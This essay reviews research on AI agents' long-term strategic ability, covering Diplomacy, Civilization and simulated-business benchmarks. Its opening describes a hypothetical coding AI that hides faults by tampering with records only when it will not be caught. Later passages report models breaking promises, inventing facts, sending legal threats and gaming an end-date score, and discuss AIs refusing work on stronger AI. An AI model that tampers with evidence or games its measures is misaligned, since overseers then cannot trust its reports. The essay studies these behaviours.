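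Others worry that AI systems will acquire long-term goals that nobody meant to give them. Suppose a company trains an AI to write code and rewards it when the first hour after the code's release goes well. Some versions of the AI learn to hide faults by tampering with the records. The company discovers this weeks later and trains the behaviour away. This training favours an AI that never tampers, but it equally favours one that tampers only when nobody will ever find out. The second kind of AI has to care about what people discover in the future. The critic who gave this example guessed a 40% chance that such tampering would become a significant problem if training methods stayed much the same. One reply is that a dishonest AI would harm companies much as a dishonest employee does, so they would have good reason to deal with the cause.

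If AI became much better than people at short-term work, people would also need AI to monitor other AI. These short-term tools would protect people only if they kept serving people's interests.

Barak and Edelman themselves mention chess, an awkward precedent for their case. In the 1990s and 2000s, a person working with a chess program could beat the program playing alone. They know of no major tournament for such teams since the much stronger AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human no longer added anything. Their case therefore depends on business and politics staying less predictable than chess.

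### Promises in Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy comes closer to politics. Seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War, and each starts with three or four armies and fleets. Units of equal strength block each other, so a player usually needs support from a second unit to advance, often another player's. The players negotiate, but they don't have to keep their promises. They then write their orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at once. Since the players start with nearly equal resources, planning and alliances largely decide who wins.

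In 2022 Meta's Cicero became the first AI to play the full game of Diplomacy at the level of strong human players. It combined a small language model, which wrote the messages, with a separate program that planned the moves. In 40 games in an online league, it scored more than twice the human average. A later analysis found that its success came mainly from its moves and less from its messages.

In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on 1.5% as much data as Cicero had used, and it beat Cicero in the version of the game without messages. A player with ten units and 26 possible orders for each has about 141 trillion combinations to choose from. The model chose for one unit at a time, taking its earlier choices into account, so it compared only 26 orders at each step.

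Ordinary language models can now play the full game of Diplomacy without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) described the board in text and had each model play France in 20 games against six copies of a small model. Larger models generally did better, and OpenAI's o3 came first.

They also checked whether four of the models kept their promises. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises in the messages, and another compared them with the next set of orders.

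| Share of promises broken | Not to attack | To stay out of the way | To attack together | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Kimi K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |
| Mistral Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |

The models mostly kept promises that required them to do nothing, but broke most of those that required them to use their own units for a joint plan. Duffy and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models considered what they would give up, since supporting an ally ties up a unit. But they also report that support orders were often invalid, and they counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so some of the apparent betrayals were probably mistakes. Either way, these models would have been unreliable allies in a long campaign.

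Good relations with other players may also have limited the score of o3, the best model. When the models could exchange messages, o3 scored only 0.65 points more than Kimi K2, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Without messages, its lead grew to 3.1 points. The researchers suggest that o3 had been less likely to take territory from players it was on good terms with.

Another of their experiments comes unusually close to testing whether a clearer aim brings power when resources are equal. Models often left their units where they were, so the researchers rewrote the instructions to demand attacks and have the model list the territories it would capture. A small model playing France won three games out of ten with the original instructions and nine out of ten with the new ones. If the instructions made no difference, a gap that large would appear in only about one such comparison in fifty.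 But the new instructions also taught the model how to use its units better, so the improvement can't be attributed to the clearer aim alone.

### Short-term goals in a Civilization game

Games in the Civilization series add a conflict between urgent investments and ones that take longer to produce benefits. A player founds cities and divides their output among soldiers, buildings, research and new settlements. In *SAGA*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) built an agent for an open-source version of Civilization and stopped play after 150 turns.

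Every six turns, the agent reviews its progress and sets new goals with deadlines, such as building two granaries within ten turns. It makes separate plans for each kind of decision, so it can change its military plan when an army approaches without cancelling its research. After each game, it writes down which decisions helped or hurt and uses those lessons in the next one.

Jin and colleagues removed the short-term goals to see what they contributed.

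| Average of ten games | With short-term goals | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Final score | 60.7 | 45.1 |
| Technologies | 13.4 | 5.9 |
| Buildings | 16.3 | 5.9 |
| Military strength | 59.3 | 67.5 |

Without the goals, the agent abandoned research halfway and switched production before finishing its buildings, but it kept reacting to threats and had a slightly stronger army. Both versions aimed for a high final score, which was too distant and vague to guide a choice between building a granary and training a soldier. A nearer goal with a deadline could guide that choice.

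Information mattered even more. The agent's score fell by 49% when the researchers stopped it from looking up details as it needed them. Lessons from earlier games also helped. Over five games on one map, the agent's score rose from 57 to 90, and several rival agents improved even more when given the same kind of lessons. In tests on four maps, the agent always did better in the fifth game than in the first, so it had learned more than the layout of one map.

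### A simulated software company

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts an AI agent in charge of NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions. The agent starts with $1 million and no customers. Its score is the cash it holds after 500 days, and the simulation ends early if the money runs out.

At the start of each simulated week, the researchers' program clears the agent's record of its past actions. The agent keeps only its instructions and an editable notes file, so it has to write down any plan it will need later. It then studies the company's sales, cancellations and complaints in a database, and writes code to set prices, buy advertising, improve the product and negotiate with large customers. It can take any number of steps before the week ends.

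The simulator then works out how customers respond. They belong to 26 groups, and each customer has a hidden limit on price and a hidden minimum standard of quality. A customer subscribes if the product meets that standard and may cancel if it no longer does. In simplified form, the number of potential new customers in a group is

reputation × market conditions × (advertising + word of mouth).

Because these factors multiply, a company that loses half its reputation also loses half the benefit of its advertising. Satisfied customers gradually improve its reputation, and unhappy ones gradually damage it.

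The delays make it hard to tell a good decision from a bad one. Suppose advertising costs $60 for each new customer, who then pays $20 a month. The company needs three months to recover the cost. If customers typically cancel after two months, it loses $20 on each, but at first the agent sees only rising sales. Meanwhile, tastes change, the economy rises and falls, and a simulated competitor raises customers' expectations, partly in response to NovaMind's own improvements.

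Chen and colleagues gave each of 16 models three attempts. Only three models finished any attempt with more than $1 million. Their best results were $12.6 million for Claude Fable 5, $11.3 million for GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.4 million for Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in its other two attempts, so judging it by its best result would badly overestimate it. Four models went bankrupt in all three attempts. Three cautious models never went bankrupt, but each lost more than 60% of its money even in its best attempt.

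The best models reached their totals in different ways. Claude Fable 5 kept a fairly small group of customers to the end and continued to revise its plans. Claude Opus 4.8 attracted many customers early and collected their money, but had no customers left by the middle of the simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol had wound down its customer base to zero by day 420. Only the cash on day 500 counted, so agents were not penalized for ending with a company that had no future.

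A simple rule beat all the models, with $15.8 million. It kept prices fixed, concentrated on a few groups of customers and adjusted the company's computing capacity to recent use. The comparison favors the rule, because the researchers had tried many versions of it in the simulation and picked the best, while each model had to learn about the market as it ran the company. Still, the result shows that a workable plan existed and that none of the models found one as good.

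### Shops, contractors and a vending machine

Several similar tests use different businesses and comparisons. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) has agents run a company that takes on contracts, about a third of them from clients who secretly demand at least three times the agreed work. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) simulates an online shop using records of 98,843 real products. *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a supermarket that must pay rent daily.

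| Simulation | Length | Starting money | Best AI result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO-Bench, Chen and colleagues | 500 days | $1 million | $12.6 million (Claude Fable 5, best of three runs) | $15.8 million for a fixed rule |
| YC-Bench, He and colleagues | 1 year | $200,000 | $1.27 million (Claude Opus 4.6, average of three) | No human players |
| MerchantBench, Shi and colleagues | 365 days | 3,000 yuan | 59,460 yuan (Qwen3.7-Max, average of three) | 217,610 yuan for people, 24,480 for a fixed rule |
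| RetailBench, Zhang and colleagues | 180 days | 30,000 | 24,351 (GPT-5.5, one run) | 131,510 for a rule with inside information |

All four measure success by final wealth, though Zhang and colleagues first measure how long the supermarket stayed open. It starts with 30,000 and pays 600 a day in rent, so it could survive for 50 days without selling anything. Four of the seven models failed between days 58 and 73. Two lasted all 180 days, but both finished with less than they started with. The rule that did so much better had access to information in the simulator that the models had to infer, so its result shows what was possible but isn't a fair comparison.

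MerchantBench has the most useful comparison with people. Its three human participants had never run an online shop, yet they made almost four times as much as the best AI. Three people are a small sample, but the gap is very large. Ten of the sixteen combinations of model and supporting software did beat the fixed rule, though.

People did not always outperform AI agents in earlier tests. Vending-Bench, a 2025 simulation, gave agents $500 and up to 2,000 messages to run a vending machine business. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, while the one person who tried it finished with $844. The model's results varied wildly between runs. Models invented facts, sent legal threats and fell into loops from which they rarely recovered. Mistakes in Vending-Bench usually show up the next day, whereas in the newer simulations the consequences of a decision take weeks to appear.

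### How the agents lose their way

Forgetting is the simplest failure. On day 282 of one MerchantBench run, Qwen3.7-Max began treating day 285 as the end of the year. It stopped adding products with 83 days left and identified the error only after day 285 had passed.

Good notes can prevent such mistakes. In YC-Bench, agents could see only their last 20 turns plus a page of notes, and He and colleagues found that using the notes was the strongest predictor of success. Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote its notes about 34 times per run and had usually listed the dishonest clients by turn 25. More capable models may take better notes and also make better decisions for other reasons, so the notes may explain only part of the success. When the researchers let four models see more of the conversation, all of them did worse beyond 20 or 30 turns.

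An agent also has to follow its own notes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote down that it should take one job at a time, then accepted four on the next turn. Suppose the whole staff can finish a job in five days and the client allows seven. Four jobs would all succeed if the agent accepted each one after finishing the last, but if the staff worked on all four at once, each would take 20 days and miss its deadline. Sonnet averaged about seven jobs at once and finished with $103,000. Gemini 3 Flash hardly took notes, but it stuck to a crude plan of repeating the same four commands every turn and finished with $394,000.

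Many agents grew passive. In one MerchantBench run, Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that its shop could not recover, and it did nothing in 355 of its remaining 523 opportunities to act. Qwen3.7-Max spent a growing share of its effort checking suppliers and a shrinking share finding new products. Such an agent keeps its goal but drifts into watching the shop instead of running it. The human players stayed active all year, but activity alone was not enough. In one set of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol used the shop's tools almost as often as the human players did and made less than a fifth as much money.

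Other agents kept a failing policy because they had misunderstood how the business worked. Claude Opus 4.8 cut its range from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322 because it believed that removing weak products would send more customers to the rest, but each product attracted its own customers, so the cuts only reduced sales. In RetailBench, agents often chose the cheapest suppliers and overlooked the returned goods and bad reviews that followed.

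Some of these failures come from the software around the model. Shi and colleagues found that final wealth was 53% higher on average when models had built-in tools for planning, memory and writing code. But Chen and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took fewer steps each day and earned less when run in popular tools for programmers.

### Better at tasks than at running things

The contrast between technical and strategic work fits Barak and Edelman's prediction that AI would make better engineers than chief executives. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the technical side by timing skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and finding the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In early 2025 this length was a little under an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. By November 2025 it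 had more than doubled twice in nine months, to almost five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. As of December 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Going from an eight-hour day to a working year of 2,000 hours requires about eight doublings. That would take less than five years at the older pace and less than three with a doubling every four months. But a year of programming to a clear specification is different from a year of running a company. Chen and colleagues shortened their simulation to 50 days, and every model they tested still finished with less than $1 million. A new company may need more than 50 days to recover its early spending, but the result suggests that the simulation's length was only part of the difficulty.

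The simulations give much less support to Barak and Edelman's reason for their prediction. They argued that long-range decisions leave little room for superior ability because the future is unpredictable. In MerchantBench, human beginners did far better than any AI, so there was plenty of room for better decisions. The agents mostly failed by forgetting, giving up or not checking whether a policy worked, and another generation of models might make these mistakes less often.

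Progress has been quick. In their best CEO-Bench runs, Claude Opus 4.7 finished with about $71,000, Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million and Claude Fable 5 with $12.6 million. The fixed rule earned only 25% more than Claude Fable 5. None of these studies tested the strongest public models of December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, and the rule might not beat them. Chen and colleagues roughly estimate that a perfect player could make about $2.2 billion.

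### What a closed simulation leaves out

A simulated year is still very different from decades of competition. NovaMind's rival follows a formula, so it cannot change its strategy, copy NovaMind's best idea, hire away NovaMind's staff or ask the government for protection. Opponents in Diplomacy do adapt, but the rules never change and each game soon ends.

The researchers also choose the goal and the end date. An agent that knows when its score will be counted can sacrifice what comes afterward to raise it, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, but a state or a movement has no set end date. Because every agent is given its goal, these tests measure how well it pursues that goal. They can't show whether it would form a vision of its own or keep one for years, which is harder than giving consistent answers to repeated questions.

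None of these studies has staged the contest that Barak and Edelman described. That would require people with AI tools to compete against AI alone in the same market, with each side reacting to the other. In MerchantBench, people ran their shops separately from the agents, so they never had to respond to a competing AI.

### Knowing when to stop

If AI systems stay better at technical work than at strategy, they will be less able to seize power. In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (2026), Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI risk, points out a disadvantage of this imbalance. AI systems increasingly help to design their successors, and one that is brilliant at research but poor at strategy might carry on doing so even though neither it nor anyone else knows how to make a much more capable AI safe. One with a better grasp of strategy might realise that this is too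 dangerous and help to persuade people to agree on a pause.

Dai therefore suggests making AI systems better strategists. Strategy at this level is hard to train because there is little real-world feedback and people have to judge the results. But Dai thinks it may be easier to train than philosophy, since its aim is clearer and AI can build up to it from smaller strategic problems. The plan makes sense only for someone who already trusts near-future AI systems, because better strategy would help those systems take over if their goals conflicted with people's.

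Other writers have proposed that AI systems should refuse to work on more powerful AI. Dai doubts this would succeed, because the systems, like the many people who still do such work, may not understand strategy well enough to refuse. A company could also treat refusal as a fault and train it away. Dai therefore wants AI systems to advise and persuade people instead of acting alone.

One reader replied that plenty of people already understand that building superintelligence now is unwise, but cannot coordinate to stop it. Good advice from an AI would not remove the rivalry between companies or countries. It might still help if all sides trusted it, because each could then be more confident that the others had heard the same warning. The same reader feared that companies would train their systems to play down the risks, which would make the advice worthless.

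Dai's plan also requires an AI to act on the dangers it notices, and current models don't always do that. In YC-Bench, Grok 4.20 correctly wrote in its notes that its company had only enough money for another month. With six days' money left, it accepted a job from a client whose previous jobs had all failed.
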